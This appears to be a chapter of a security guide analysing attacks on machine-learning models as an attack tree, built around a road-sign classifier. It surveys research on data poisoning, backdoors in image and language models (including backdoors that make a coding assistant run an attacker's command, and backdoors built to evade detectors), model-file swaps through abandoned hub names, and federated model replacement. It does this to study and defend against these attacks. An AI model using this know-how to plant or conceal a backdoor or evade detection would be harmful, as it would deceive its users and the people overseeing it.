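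Contributor accounts are the easiest route to start with but may be hard to use at scale. *Mithridates* (2023), which presents a way to audit training systems, notes that an attacker who needs many accounts has to create them, maintain them and avoid moderators, and that data collectors can set quotas for each source. If the road-sign company accepts at most 200 pictures per account, an attacker needs 20 accounts to supply 4,000 pictures. If the labellers also catch nine out of ten false labels, the attacker needs 40,000 uploads from 200 accounts, and the company would have reason to be suspicious after rejecting 36,000 pictures of stop signs.

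User feedback is easy to overlook because it arrives after the model is in use. NSA's *AI Data Security* (2025), written with other American, British, Australian and New Zealand agencies, tells companies to protect feedback to the same standard as training data.

The three children of the data-poisoning node form an AND because each one is necessary. Without access, the attacker cannot get bad pictures into the system. If the checks remove those pictures, or if they are never used for training, they cannot affect the model's weights. According to *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (2022), an attacker who has not broken into the defender's database can normally only add data and wait for the model to be retrained.

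Blocking any one of the three therefore stops the branch, but the block has to be complete. Closing the contributor accounts does not block (a), because four other routes remain under the OR node. A filter blocks (b) only if the pictures it misses are too few to shift the decision. Leaf (h) is the simplest to block, because the company could stop retraining, but the model would then never learn new signs. A waiting period for new pictures is more practical. It gives the company time to discover a bad source before the next training run, but it does not help against a source that nobody suspects.

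### Expired domains and the Carlini study

For years, most poisoning research assumed that the attacker could change the training data and studied the effects. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) studied how an attacker could make those changes. They examined ten image datasets published as lists of web addresses with captions or names, which meant that anyone training on them had to download the images from those addresses. Web domains expire when their owners stop paying, and whoever buys an expired domain can put new images at the old addresses. Carlini and colleagues call this split-view poisoning, because the person who compiled the list and the person who downloads the images see different things.

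The researchers looked up every domain in the lists in May and August 2022, identified those that had expired and were for sale, and compared each domain's price with the number of images it would control. For no more than $60 a year, an attacker could control at least 0.01% of each dataset, which is about 40,000 images in LAION-400M, a list of about 400 million. New datasets were also vulnerable because domains could expire while the list was being compiled. COYO-700M took nearly a year to compile, and on the day it was released, 0.1% of its images were on expired domains that together cost less than $1,000.

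Carlini and colleagues then bought six domains from each dataset and recorded who asked for the images. They answered every request with an error message, so they poisoned nobody's data. Over six months they counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned.

In a laboratory test, Carlini and colleagues replaced 1,000 images, or 0.00025% of the total, in a copy of LAION-400M and trained a model on it. The model misclassified a chosen image as intended 60% of the time. Each attack targeted only one image, so the result is limited evidence about whether the method could make a model misclassify a whole class. The researchers also searched two datasets for signs that someone had already used the method. They found one suspicious domain, but it belonged to a speculator who was showing advertisements.

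In response to the study, six datasets, including LAION-400M, began to publish a cryptographic hash of each image, a short code computed from the file that changes if the file does. Carlini and colleagues added an option to the most popular download program to discard images whose hashes do not match. However, between the paper's first release and its revision, three large datasets appeared without hashes.

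Hash checks also reject many harmless images, because resizing a picture or saving it in another format changes the hash. Of the 3.3 million images in a dataset from 2018, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million had a matching hash, so a company that enforced the check would lose the other 1.8 million. A matching hash also shows only that the image hasn't changed since the publisher hashed it, so the check offers no protection if the image was already poisoned by then.

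The same study describes an attack that depends on timing. Wikipedia publishes copies of its articles on a regular schedule, and an attacker can make a false edit just before an article is copied. Editors may correct the article within minutes, but the error remains in the copy. Carlini and colleagues estimated that an attacker could get false edits into 6.5% of English articles in this way, if Wikipedia did not block or slow down the attacker's accounts. They recommended copying articles in random order or holding each copy for review. The road-sign company would have the same weakness if contributors knew when it collects pictures for retraining.

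### What filters catch

A human labeller can easily spot a stop sign mislabelled "speed limit 50". To make the poison harder to detect, an attacker can use clean-label poisoning, which leaves the label correct and alters the pixels slightly. *SAGE* (Han, Atefi and colleagues, 2026) cites a test in which 48 professional annotators missed over 86% of such poisons.

SAGE is a filter that starts from a few images that experts have confirmed as clean or poisoned. The main experiment used 22 of these, with two clean images from each of ten classes and two poisons. A neural network trained on a different dataset measures how similar every other training image is to each of the 22. For each training image, the filter weights the 22 by their similarity to it, and discards the image if the two poisons have at least half of the total weight.

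Han and colleagues tested SAGE, a defence that discards suspected poisons from the training set, against three targeted attacks at three strengths. They hid 500 triggerless poisons among 50,000 images. SAGE found at least 480 of the 500 on average in every setting. It discarded 1.5% to 2.0% of the training set, and between a third and a half of the discarded images were clean. SAGE reduced the attacks' success rate from between 15% and 100% of trials to at most 5%.

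A filter can stop an attack by throwing away much of the data, so the number of images it discards matters. Against one attack, SAGE and an older filter called EPIC both reduced the attack's success rate to 5%, but SAGE discarded about 900 images and EPIC about 20,000. On a harder dataset with 200 classes, SAGE found only about half the poisoned images, but the attack's success rate fell from 30% to 10%.

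SAGE requires somebody to have already found a poisoned image, which is a problem for a company facing its first attack. It also discarded several times as many clean images when the verified clean images did not cover all classes evenly, so the road-sign company would need verified images of every type of sign. The results concern attacks on single images, and a filter might do better or worse against poisoning of a whole class.

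Filters that look only for unusual data have a weaker record. *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026), a survey, describes most defences applied during training as largely ineffective against clean-label poisons, which look statistically normal. In a language-model experiment in *Poison Once, Refuse Forever* (2025), discarding the half of the training data with the highest loss removed 48% of the poisons, about as many as discarding half at random. Even a high detection rate may not be enough. In *Clustering Unsupervised Representations as Defense against Poisoning Attacks* (2026), a study of triggers in speech commands, a filter removed over 98% of the poisons in most cases, but a few dozen remaining poisons could sharply increase the attack success rate.

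Provenance records, which show where each picture came from and who changed it, work even when a poisoned picture looks normal. NSA recommends keeping them in a signed log that allows new entries but no deletions. If the road-sign company catches one contributor cheating, it can use the log to find and remove everything else that person uploaded. Those pictures could also serve as the confirmed poisons that SAGE needs. NSA is more cautious about filtering, which it calls a "best-effort endeavor" for datasets collected from the web.

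### How much data attackers really control

Many poisoning experiments let the attacker alter far more training data than a real attacker could reach. For *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023) surveyed 271 people who work with AI and compared their answers with the assumptions in research papers. In 13 of the 16 poisoning papers they considered, the attacker altered between 10% and 30% of the training data, and in the other three the attacker altered more. Yet 71.6% of the practitioners said outsiders had no access to their training data, and only 6.6% said the data were public.

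Training data that outsiders cannot reach inside a company may still have come from public sources, where someone could have tampered with it earlier. In a survey by Grosse and colleagues, 47.1% of the practitioners whose training data was closed to outsiders used no public data, but about 17% took more than half of their data from public sources. The survey did not establish how carefully they checked the public data.

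A second reply is that some attacks need very little data, as the experiments with 1% and 0.00025% show. *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* (2020) compared attacks under the same conditions and concluded that the share of data an attacker can modify is not a useful measure for comparing them. But the experiments with these small shares changed the output only for single images. They do not show that an attacker could make a model misread half of all stop signs with so little data, so the objection is stronger against the road-sign root than against targeted poisoning.

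The 4,000 mislabelled stop signs in the example fall between the two, because they make up less than 2% of the data but half of one class. To judge whether an attacker could supply that many, the company should count how many stop-sign pictures each outside source contributed to its last training run. A source that supplied 50 is a minor concern even if all 50 were mislabelled, but one that supplied 3,000 should be checked separately.

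## Backdoors: planting a hidden trigger

A company can find the damage from data poisoning by testing the model on ordinary stop signs. A backdoor is harder to find because it causes errors only on signs with the trigger, and at first only the attacker knows what the trigger looks like.

A backdoored model meets two conditions at once: high clean accuracy, and a high attack success rate when the trigger is present. *From Internal Diagnosis to External Auditing* (2026) defines both measures for an image classifier as probabilities:

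clean accuracy = P( f(x) = y )

attack success rate = P( f(T(x)) = t, given that y ≠ t )

- f(x) is the class that the model gives to picture x, and y is the correct class.
- T(x) is the same picture with the trigger added.
- t is the wrong class that the attacker wants.

In the road-sign tree, the second measure covers only stop signs, and any speed limit counts as t. With these definitions, the second measure is the success rate s in the condition c × s ≥ 0.5.

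A clean model can score above zero on the second measure because it makes ordinary mistakes. *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking* (2026) reports that models trained on correct labels classified 0.1% of trucks with a trigger as deer, and 6.1% of dogs with a trigger as cats. An analyst should therefore run a clean model on the same pictures before attributing the errors to a backdoor.

In *Vulnerability of Machine Learning*, Cinà distinguishes backdoors from targeted poisoning because a backdoor affects every input that contains the trigger. A backdoor therefore suits the root goal better, since one sticker design can work on signs the attacker has never photographed.

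Ordinary accuracy testing measures only the first condition. Suppose the company tests each model on 20,000 held-out pictures, including 400 stop signs, and one of those stop signs carries the trigger by chance. The resulting error lowers overall accuracy by 0.005 percentage points and accuracy on stop signs by 0.25 points, so even measuring stop signs separately reveals almost nothing. A larger test set doesn't help unless somebody adds pictures of the trigger to it.

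### BadNets

Much of the research on backdoors in neural networks goes back to *BadNets* (2017), by Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, which used road signs as its main example. They considered a customer who pays someone else to train a model and accepts the result if it is accurate enough on held-out pictures. A dishonest trainer adds mislabeled pictures containing the trigger to the training data.

Gu and colleagues used a dataset of 8,612 pictures of American road signs in three classes: stop, speed limit and warning. They tried three triggers, each about the size of a Post-it note on the sign.

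| Trigger | Clean signs read correctly, average | Clean speed-limit signs read correctly | Stop signs with trigger read as speed limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (honest model) | 90.0% | 88.3% | – |
| Yellow square | 89.3% | 82.9% | 90.3% |
| Picture of a bomb | 87.1% | 76.3% | 94.2% |
| Picture of a flower | 90.2% | 84.7% | 93.7% |

On average, the backdoored models classified clean signs about as well as the model without a backdoor, so they would probably pass an accuracy test. But their accuracy on speed-limit signs was 3.6 to 12 points lower. Chance may explain part of this drop, but a company that compared accuracy on each class with that of its previous model might have become suspicious of the version with the bomb trigger.

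Gu and colleagues added these triggers to the pictures using software. For a physical test, they stuck a yellow Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it, and the model classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence. One photograph is little evidence of how well the attack works in rain, in darkness or at different distances. Even if the success rates in the table held on the road, the attacker would need stickers on enough signs to cover about 53% to 55% of the times the fleet passes a sign.

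### The branch in more detail

The first version of the backdoor branch included only one way to plant a backdoor, but Gu and colleagues allow their attacker to add training pictures, change the training program's settings or set the weights directly. The new version has an OR node for these methods. It also has a leaf for the backdoor surviving until it is used, a step the first version left out.

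- Backdoor (SAND)
  - Plant the backdoor (OR)
    - Through the training data (AND)
      - (a)* Get write access to the training data
      - (c) Images with the trigger pass the checks and implant a backdoor
      - (h)* The images are in the data for a retraining run
    - (i) Tamper with the training program, its settings or its random numbers
    - (j) Supply starting weights that already contain a backdoor
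  - (k) The backdoor survives later training and testing
  - (d)* Put stickers on enough signs

Leaf (i) covers a dishonest training service, or someone who tampers with a software library. Rezaei and Liu (2019), in *Security of Deep Learning Methodologies*, call this interference "logic corruption". Leaf (j) covers the publisher of the general image model that the company downloaded. Overwriting the finished weights file belongs in the model-replacement branch because it requires the access described in leaf (e).

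For leaf (k), passing the release test is usually easier than surviving further training. How hard it is to survive depends on how the attacker planted the backdoor. If the poisoned pictures stay in the dataset, every retraining run plants the backdoor again, but retraining does not replant a backdoor that came from downloaded weights.

Gu and colleagues tested whether a backdoor in downloaded weights could survive retraining. They took a backdoored network for American signs and retrained its last layers on clean pictures of Swedish signs. The new network classified 74.9% of clean signs correctly, slightly more than the 72.7% for one built from a network without a backdoor. With the trigger present, its accuracy fell to 61.6%, compared with 70.2% for the other network. The backdoor survived in a weaker form, but they measured only the loss of accuracy, so the results don't show whether an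 attacker could still choose which wrong class the network outputs. Retraining every layer might weaken a backdoor further, although Rezaei and Liu report that even then the layers that extract features stay close to the originals.

Counting the five routes under leaf (a), the branch has seven minimal attacks. Five go through the training data, one through (i) and one through (j). All seven include leaves (k) and (d), so a reliable way to remove backdoors would block the whole branch, whereas vetting contributors blocks one attack.

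### How many poisoned examples a backdoor needs

Researchers long described the amount of poison as a percentage of the training data. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested whether that percentage matters for language models. The team came from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and universities.

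Souly and colleagues trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion weights. A larger model normally trains on more text, so they used about 20 tokens (words or parts of words) for every weight. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on double that amount, to separate the effect of the amount of data from that of model size. Each training set contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, scattered at random.

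The backdoor was meant to make the model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. To test it, the researchers added the phrase to 300 prompts and measured the rise in perplexity, which is higher when text is harder to predict. A rise of 50 meant the text was noticeably broken. With 250 poisoned documents, perplexity rose by more than 200 in models of every size, while 100 documents were not enough. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest, so a share more than 20 times smaller had a similar effect.

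The pattern held in other tests. In one, the trigger made a model with 6.9 billion weights switch from English to German. The researchers varied the poisoned share from 0.1% to 5%, and success still depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen. In another, they further trained a finished chat model to answer harmful requests when the trigger was present. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to the attack.

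The study covers simple behaviours, in text, in models of up to 13 billion weights, so it doesn't show that 250 examples would be enough for every backdoor. Souly and colleagues also didn't demonstrate a backdoor that lasts through the realistic further training that turns a raw language model into a product. Continued training on clean text slowly weakened the language-switching backdoor. The results therefore concern leaf (c) much more than leaf (k).

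In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested whether a backdoor survives later training on clean data. They poisoned the raw training text of models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights, then put each model through three stages of clean training to make it an assistant that runs commands on a computer. The backdoor made the assistant run an attacker's command. They counted the attack as successful on a prompt if at least one of 32 attempts produced the command. With a trigger that occurs in ordinary file names, the success rate was 13.1% for the smallest model, 51.9% for the middle one and 92.7% for the largest. With a rare string of characters as the trigger, it was only 10.5% for the largest. Tests on clean inputs did not reveal the backdoor.

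Those figures come from poisoning 0.1% of the training data, or about 100 million tokens, compared with 420,000 tokens in the 250 documents Souly and colleagues used. Hu and colleagues also tried 0.0005%, about 500,000 tokens, and the attack's success rate on the largest model was still above zero. The two studies planted different behaviours, but a backdoor that survives later training may need far more poisoned data than one that only has to appear at first.

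### What a fixed count does to the cost

A backdoor that needs a fixed share of the training data requires more poisoned examples as the dataset grows, while one that needs a fixed count requires the same number whatever the dataset's size. Suppose again that the road-sign company accepts at most 200 pictures per account and its labellers catch nine out of ten false labels. The table compares an attack that needs 1% of the data with one that needs 500 accepted pictures.

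| Training pictures | Accounts needed for 1% | Accounts needed for 500 pictures |
|---|---|---|
| 200,000 | 100 | 25 |
| 2 million | 1,000 | 25 |
| 20 million | 10,000 | 25 |

The figure of 500 is invented, since Souly and colleagues tested only text. The company could estimate its own figure by planting a harmless trigger in a test copy of its data and increasing the number of poisoned examples until the backdoor works.

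If an attack needs a fixed number of poisoned pictures, a company can't protect itself by collecting more clean ones. A larger dataset may even help the attacker, because it usually draws on more sources, and each one is another way in. Better checks make the attack harder. If the labellers caught 99 out of 100 false labels, an attacker who needed to get 500 past them would need 250 accounts.

Adding clean data to a training set can make poisoning more effective. In *Homeopathic Learning* (2026), two language models were trained on poisoned examples to adopt a persona. The models adopted it at most 8.3% of the time on average when the training set included up to 1,000 clean examples, but 71.9% and 77.3% of the time when it included 20,000.

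The poisoned share of the training data still matters for attacks that aim at general damage. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, trained language models on text with a poisoned share ε and measured Δ, the relative rise in perplexity on clean text. They found that Δ approximately follows a power law, C × ε^a, where C and a depend on the model and how long it has trained. An analyst may therefore need a count of poisoned examples to estimate leaf (c), but a share to estimate how much a poisoning attack lowers overall accuracy.

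### Backdoors that no test can find

Inspecting the finished model may not stop every backdoor at leaf (k). In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved that inspection can fail completely if the attacker trains the model. In their example, a bank hires a firm to train a classifier that approves or refuses loans. The firm keeps a secret key that lets it get any application approved by changing it slightly, perhaps in the last digits of the amount.

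One of their constructions defeats a black-box tester, who can only send inputs and see outputs. It uses a digital signature, which only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. The trainer adds a part to the network that checks each input for a valid signature and changes the output if it finds one. The tester would have to forge a signature to find any input on which the altered network differs from the original. The proof works for any classifier and assumes only that one-way functions (functions that are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse) exist. However, someone who can examine the network's weights may notice the part that checks signatures.

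Another construction hides the backdoor even from a white-box tester, who sees all the weights and the training data. It applies to random Fourier features, a method in which the first layer's weights are random numbers and training adjusts only the last layer. The dishonest trainer replaces the random numbers with others that look random but contain a hidden pattern, and otherwise follows the method. Telling these numbers from random ones would require solving problems about high-dimensional grids, called lattices, that cryptographers believe are infeasible to solve.

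The white-box proof doesn't cover the road-sign classifier, because training changes many layers of a modern image network. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) works on extending cryptographic undetectability to such networks. The black-box proof does cover the classifier, but the signature has to reach it intact, and dirt, weather or camera movement could corrupt a signature printed on a sticker. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that error-correcting codes could make their backdoor less fragile, but this doesn't settle whether a printed sticker could carry a signature in practice.

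They also show that a trainer can rewrite any network so that gradient descent, the usual training method, leaves it unchanged. This would satisfy the part of leaf (k) about later training, although a company would presumably notice that its training had no effect. They propose a defence that averages the classifier's answers over many noisy copies of an input, which neutralises triggers that are small compared with the noise. A sticker is a large change, and noise strong enough to mask it would probably make the sign unreadable too.

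### Detection and removal in practice

Kaneko (2026) proves in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* that these guarantees don't extend to an attacker who works only through the labels of poisoned data. The attacker's training program takes examples with and without the trigger and produces a model that tells the two apart. A defender with as many labelled examples can run the same program and get an equally good detector. The attacker's training therefore could not have planted a trigger that no program could learn from examples.

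Kaneko tested this on four language models with triggers that depended on a secret key. When the key was a single position in a list of numbers, the attacker's models detected the trigger with 86% to 94% accuracy and the defender's with 85% to 93%. When the key was spread over the whole list, neither did better than guessing. Kaneko also sorted earlier work by how the backdoor entered the model. The cryptographic backdoors all entered through the weights, the random numbers used in training, or the attacker's direct choice of what the model computes. In the road-sign tree, they belong under leaves (i) and (j).

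The proof does not cover attackers who fine-tune the poisoned pictures, and it assumes that the defender has examples of the trigger. The road-sign company would soon have plenty, because the root goal requires stickers at half of all passings. It could compare its logs with its map of stop signs to find the pictures its system misread, then look for what they have in common. It would get those pictures only after the attack had begun, but the attacker needs a whole week to reach the goal, which could give the company time to respond.

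Finding a backdoor before anyone uses it is harder. Microsoft's scanner *Trigger in the Haystack* found 36 of 41 poisoned language models and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). The scanner relies on a model repeating parts of its poisoned training examples when it generates text freely. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested this assumption on a backdoor triggered by a topic and tone instead of fixed words, and only 1 of 512 generated texts was related to the backdoor.

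Detectors can also fail against attackers who know how they work. The method in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) examines the weights without running the model. It correctly identified part of the trigger for all 14 ordinary backdoors, but for none of the 16 cases in which the attacker had designed the attack to evade it.

Other detectors examine inputs as they arrive. On a language model with 8 billion weights, the detector in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) rated an input with a simple trigger as more anomalous than a clean one about 99% of the time. For a fleet of vehicles, the number of false alarms would matter more than this score, because nearly every sign they see is clean.

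For images, Han and colleagues tested their filter SAGE on four backdoor attacks in which 1% of the training pictures were poisoned but correctly labeled. After filtering, the attacks succeeded between 13% and 46% of the time, and clean accuracy fell by at most 2.4 points. Even at 46%, an attacker who put a sticker on every stop sign would miss the root goal's threshold of one half. However, the pictures showed animals and vehicles, and a real attacker might submit more poisoned pictures. A rival filter, FLARE, left lower success rates in three of the four attacks but reduced clean accuracy to between 46% and 55%.

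A company can also try to repair a finished model by fine-tuning it on clean data. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* notes that this always works if the fine-tuning continues long enough, because it then amounts to retraining. Shorter repairs are unpredictable. In *TARE* (2026), the same fine-tuning method left an average attack success rate of 1.5% on one set of backdoored models and 36.9% on another. Repairs can also do harm that average accuracy hides. *Rethinking Backdoor Repair Evaluation* (2026) cites work in which removing a backdoor particularly damaged performance on the class that the attacker had chosen as the output, which in the road-sign classifier would be speed-limit signs.

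Some repairs don't require finding the backdoor. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues proved in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (2024) that a defender can sometimes weaken or remove even an undetectable backdoor. Their methods rely on mathematical regularities in the correct answers, which the attacker can't change, so they work only for problems with such regularities.

An analyst who assigns a single value to leaf (k) will therefore misjudge at least some of the attacks above it. A backdoor planted through a contributor's pictures has to get past filters, and the company may be able to reconstruct its trigger, while a dishonest training service can choose a design that inspection is unlikely to find. The simplest correction is to give each way of planting the backdoor a separate copy of leaf (k) with its own value.

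## Model replacement: putting the attacker's model in place

An attacker who poisons training data, or uses it to plant a backdoor, relies on the company's training to pick up the change. Model replacement doesn't, and the term covers two different attacks. In a file swap, the attacker replaces the model's weights file with their own in a repository, build system or update channel. The other attack applies only to federated learning, in which many participants train one model by sending weight changes to a central server. A dishonest participant sends a change so large that it outweighs everyone else's.

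### Swapping the file

An attacker who wants to swap the model file first needs write or publish access to it. Depending on where the swap happens, the replacement may then have to pass the release test, integrity checks that compare it with the file the company meant to send, or both.

| Place of the swap | Who could do it | Check that could still stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Storage, before the release test | Storage administrators, or an intruder with their password | The release test |
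| Build system, between the test and signing | Build engineers, or someone who has taken over a build account | A comparison with the tested file |
| Update channel, after signing | Staff who run the update server, or whoever controls the network | The signature check in the vehicle |

If the swap happens before the release test, the company itself tests, signs and delivers the attacker's model. Only the release test can stop this attack, and it should measure accuracy on stop signs separately. The attacker could respond to such a test by installing a backdoored model, but would then have to put stickers on enough signs, which adds leaf (d) to this route.

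An attacker who replaces the model after the release test can use one as inaccurate as they like, because only the integrity checks remain. A signature doesn't help if the company signs whatever file the build system produces. To catch a replacement made before signing, the release team can record the file's hash when they test it and check that the hash still matches just before they sign.

### Abandoned names on public hubs

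Some of the best-documented weaknesses concern who can publish a model under a given name. Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, identifies each model by the author's name and the model's name, and many programs download models by these names alone. In *Model Namespace Reuse*, a study for the security company Palo Alto Networks, Saraf and Balassiano (2025) showed that when an author deletes their account, anyone can register the author's name again and upload a different model under the old model's name.

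A deleted model causes an error that someone may notice. A transferred model is more dangerous because Hugging Face redirects requests from the old name to the new one, so programs that use the old name keep working. If the previous owner deletes the old account and an attacker registers its name, the redirection stops and those programs load the attacker's model without interruption.

Saraf and Balassiano tried this on Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry, two cloud services that let customers run models from Hugging Face. On each service they found orphaned models, whose authors' accounts no longer existed, then registered one of the account names and uploaded a model containing hidden code. When they deployed the models, the code gave them access to the machines the models ran on. They also found thousands of open-source projects that relied on names an attacker could take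 over. They told Google in February 2025, and Google now scans for orphaned models every day and stops customers from deploying them on Vertex AI.

These were demonstrations by the researchers, who reported no criminal use of the method. They took control of machines and did not try to change a classifier's answers. Their work is good evidence that an outsider can acquire the right to publish, but it doesn't show whether a replacement classifier would pass a release test. Protect AI's *Unveiling AI/ML Supply Chain Attacks* describes attackers who, instead of taking over an abandoned name, register organisation names that resemble or match those of well-known companies.

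For the road-sign company, such a takeover would affect the general image model it downloads before training. If its program fetches that model by name for every training run, whoever controls the name supplies the starting weights. The attack therefore belongs under leaf (j), which so far has covered only the original publisher. It would count as a file swap only if the company put the downloaded model into its vehicles without further training.

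Saraf and Balassiano recommend tying each download to one exact revision of the model, or keeping a scanned copy in the company's own storage. Either measure protects against a later swap, but not against a model that was already bad when the company chose it.

### What a signature proves

A publisher signs a model by producing a digital signature for a hash of its files, so that anyone can check whether the files have changed since. Google (2023) proposed signing models with Sigstore, a system already used to sign ordinary software. *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025) announced a tool that signs models of any format and size, using Sigstore or other kinds of keys. According to HiddenLayer, a security company that helped lead the project, NVIDIA's model catalogue and Google's Kaggle are adopting the standard. Saraf and Balassiano had found models on Kaggle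 open to name takeover.

In Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML*, the person checking a model supplies the signature, the signer's expected identity and the login service that verifies that identity. A successful check proves that whoever controlled that identity signed exactly these files. This is useful because the team that trains a large general model is usually not the team that deploys it, as noted by OpenSSF, the foundation that hosts the tool.

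A signature can reveal only changes made after signing. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) describes the purpose as detecting tampering after training, so a model trained on poisoned data can still carry a valid signature. Someone who takes over an abandoned name can also sign their own upload, which verification will catch only if it requires the previous publisher's identity. An attacker who steals the company's signing key can sign any model as the company.

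Another gap is that old versions still have valid signatures. An attacker who controls the update server could send the vehicles an earlier model with a known weakness, unless the vehicles refuse any version older than the one they are running. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025) covers tamper-proof records of a model's metadata as well as the weights. Such records could help a company trace a model's history, but someone would still have to judge whether that history was sound.

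### Overwhelming a federated round

Suppose the company stops collecting pictures from its fleet and lets the vehicles train the classifier themselves. In each round, the server sends the current model to some of the vehicles. Each one trains it on its own pictures and sends back the change in the weights. Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues (2018), in *How To Backdoor Federated Learning*, write the server's calculation as:

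G′ = G + (η/n) × [(L₁ − G) + … + (Lₘ − G)]

- G is the current joint model and G′ is the next one.
- n is the number of participants in total, and m is the number that the server picks for this round.
- Lᵢ is participant i's model after local training, so Lᵢ − G is that participant's update.
- η is the server's learning rate, which controls how strongly the updates change the joint model.

The attacker is participant m and wants the next joint model to be X, a model trained in private. Putting X in place of G′ gives:

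X − G = (η/n) × [(Lₘ − G) + the sum of the other updates]

When training is nearly finished, the honest updates point in different directions and mostly cancel out, so the attacker can treat their sum as zero. The model to submit is then:

Lₘ = G + (n/η) × (X − G)

The attacker multiplies the desired change by n/η, which cancels the server's factor of η/n.

With 100 participants and η = 1, the multiplier is 100. Say the attacker wants to move a single weight from 0.50 to 0.53. If the attacker submits 0.53, the server divides the change of 0.03 by 100, and the weight moves only to 0.5003. If the attacker submits 3.50, the change is 3.00, and the weight moves to 0.53. Treating the sum of the other updates as zero causes little error. If they added up to 0.20, the weight would end up at 0.532.

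Bagdasaryan and colleagues tested the attack in 2018 with these same numbers. They divided 50,000 small pictures among 100 participants, and the server picked ten participants in each round. The backdoor made the model classify cars with a certain feature, such as green paint or racing stripes, as birds. After one attacker took part in one round, the model made this error almost 100% of the time, and its accuracy on other pictures was unaffected. The backdoor then weakened gradually. An attacker who only poisoned their own training pictures could not plant the backdoor in a single round.

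Over 100 rounds, an attacker who controlled 1% of the participants did as well as a data poisoner who controlled 20%. In a second experiment, on predicting the next word, controlling eight of about 80,000 participants was enough for the backdoor to work half the time.

The "almost 100%" image result comes from a narrow test. For each feature, the experimenters used 1,000 rotated and cropped copies of just three pictures that the attacker had not trained on. They also made sure that only the attacker had pictures with the feature. When honest participants have similar pictures, the backdoor fades from the joint model faster. An attacker using a rare sticker on the road would probably have the same advantage, since other vehicles would seldom photograph it before the attack.

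Federated systems may use secure aggregation, a cryptographic protocol that protects participants' privacy by showing the server only the combined updates. The server then cannot tell that one update was 100 times larger than intended, or who sent it. Bagdasaryan and colleagues found that even without the protocol, an attacker who knew the detection method could train a model to pass as normal.

### How many participants an attacker could control

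Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2021), in *Back to the Drawing Board*, reply that experiments assume far too many dishonest participants, commonly 20% to 50% in the research they reviewed. Google's Gboard keyboard has about a billion installations, so even 25% would mean 250 million phones. Shejwalkar and colleagues consider 0.01% a realistic upper limit for attackers who manipulate updates directly, because these attackers have to break into each device and keep control of it. They put the limit at 0.1% for attackers who only poison the data on a device.

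Sampling protects large systems further. If 0.01% of participants are dishonest and the server picks 50 per round, only about one round in 200 includes a dishonest participant. Shejwalkar and colleagues also argue that anyone who can control at least a tenth of the devices is probably an insider, who could attack the server instead.

They tested attacks that try to lower overall accuracy. With plain averaging and 0.01% of participants dishonest, accuracy fell from 86.6% to 82.9% on CIFAR-10, the image dataset Bagdasaryan and colleagues had used. It fell from 85.4% to 76.4% on a dataset called Purchase, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that plain averaging is highly robust. For a third dataset, the paper reports a loss of ten points in one place and about two in another. The case for robustness is stronger when the server limits the size of each update, because most attacks then lower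 accuracy by less than one point, even with 1% of participants dishonest.

We can learn little from these results about whether an attacker could reach the root goal. A model that misreads half the stop signs may lose only one point of overall accuracy, which is about the loss that Shejwalkar and colleagues treat as negligible. They left backdoors out of their experiments, so their results don't contradict those of Bagdasaryan and colleagues.

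Their argument about the attacker's costs also applies to backdoors, but it depends on the number of participants. In a fleet of 1,000 vehicles, one compromised vehicle is 0.1% of the participants, ten times their limit. If the server picks 50 vehicles per round, that vehicle takes part in one round out of 20 on average. However, an attacker can join a keyboard's training by buying a phone for about $25, whereas the road-sign company owns its vehicles. The most likely attacker is therefore someone who already works on them, such as a mechanic.

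More recent papers still make different assumptions. *Mitigating Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning Using PPA and MiniMax Game Theory* (2026) calls model replacement highly effective but less realistic in practical systems. *BackFed* (2025), a standard set of tests for federated backdoors, focuses on attacks over many rounds because they are more practical. Its single-round test of model replacement still assumes that the attacker controls 10% of all participants, a thousand times the limit that Shejwalkar and colleagues propose.

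### Clipping and robust averaging

The server can make replacement harder by changing how it combines updates. Clipping shrinks every update whose overall size exceeds a limit τ. Robust averaging replaces the plain average with a rule that gives less influence to extreme updates.

The table applies several rules to the weight that the attacker wanted to move from 0.50 to 0.53. It assumes that the nine honest changes are evenly spaced from −0.04 to +0.04 and that the attacker's is +3.00. The last column gives the accuracy that Shejwalkar and colleagues report with 1,000 participants and no attack.

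| Rule | What the server does | New weight | Accuracy without an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | Averages all updates | 0.5300 | 86.6% |
| Clipping (τ = 0.05) | Shrinks large updates, then averages | 0.5005 | 86.6% |
| Trimmed mean | Drops the highest and lowest values, averages the rest | 0.5005 | 86.6% |
| Median | Takes the middle value | 0.5005 | 84.2% |
| Krum | Keeps only the update closest to its neighbours | About 0.50 | 46.9% |

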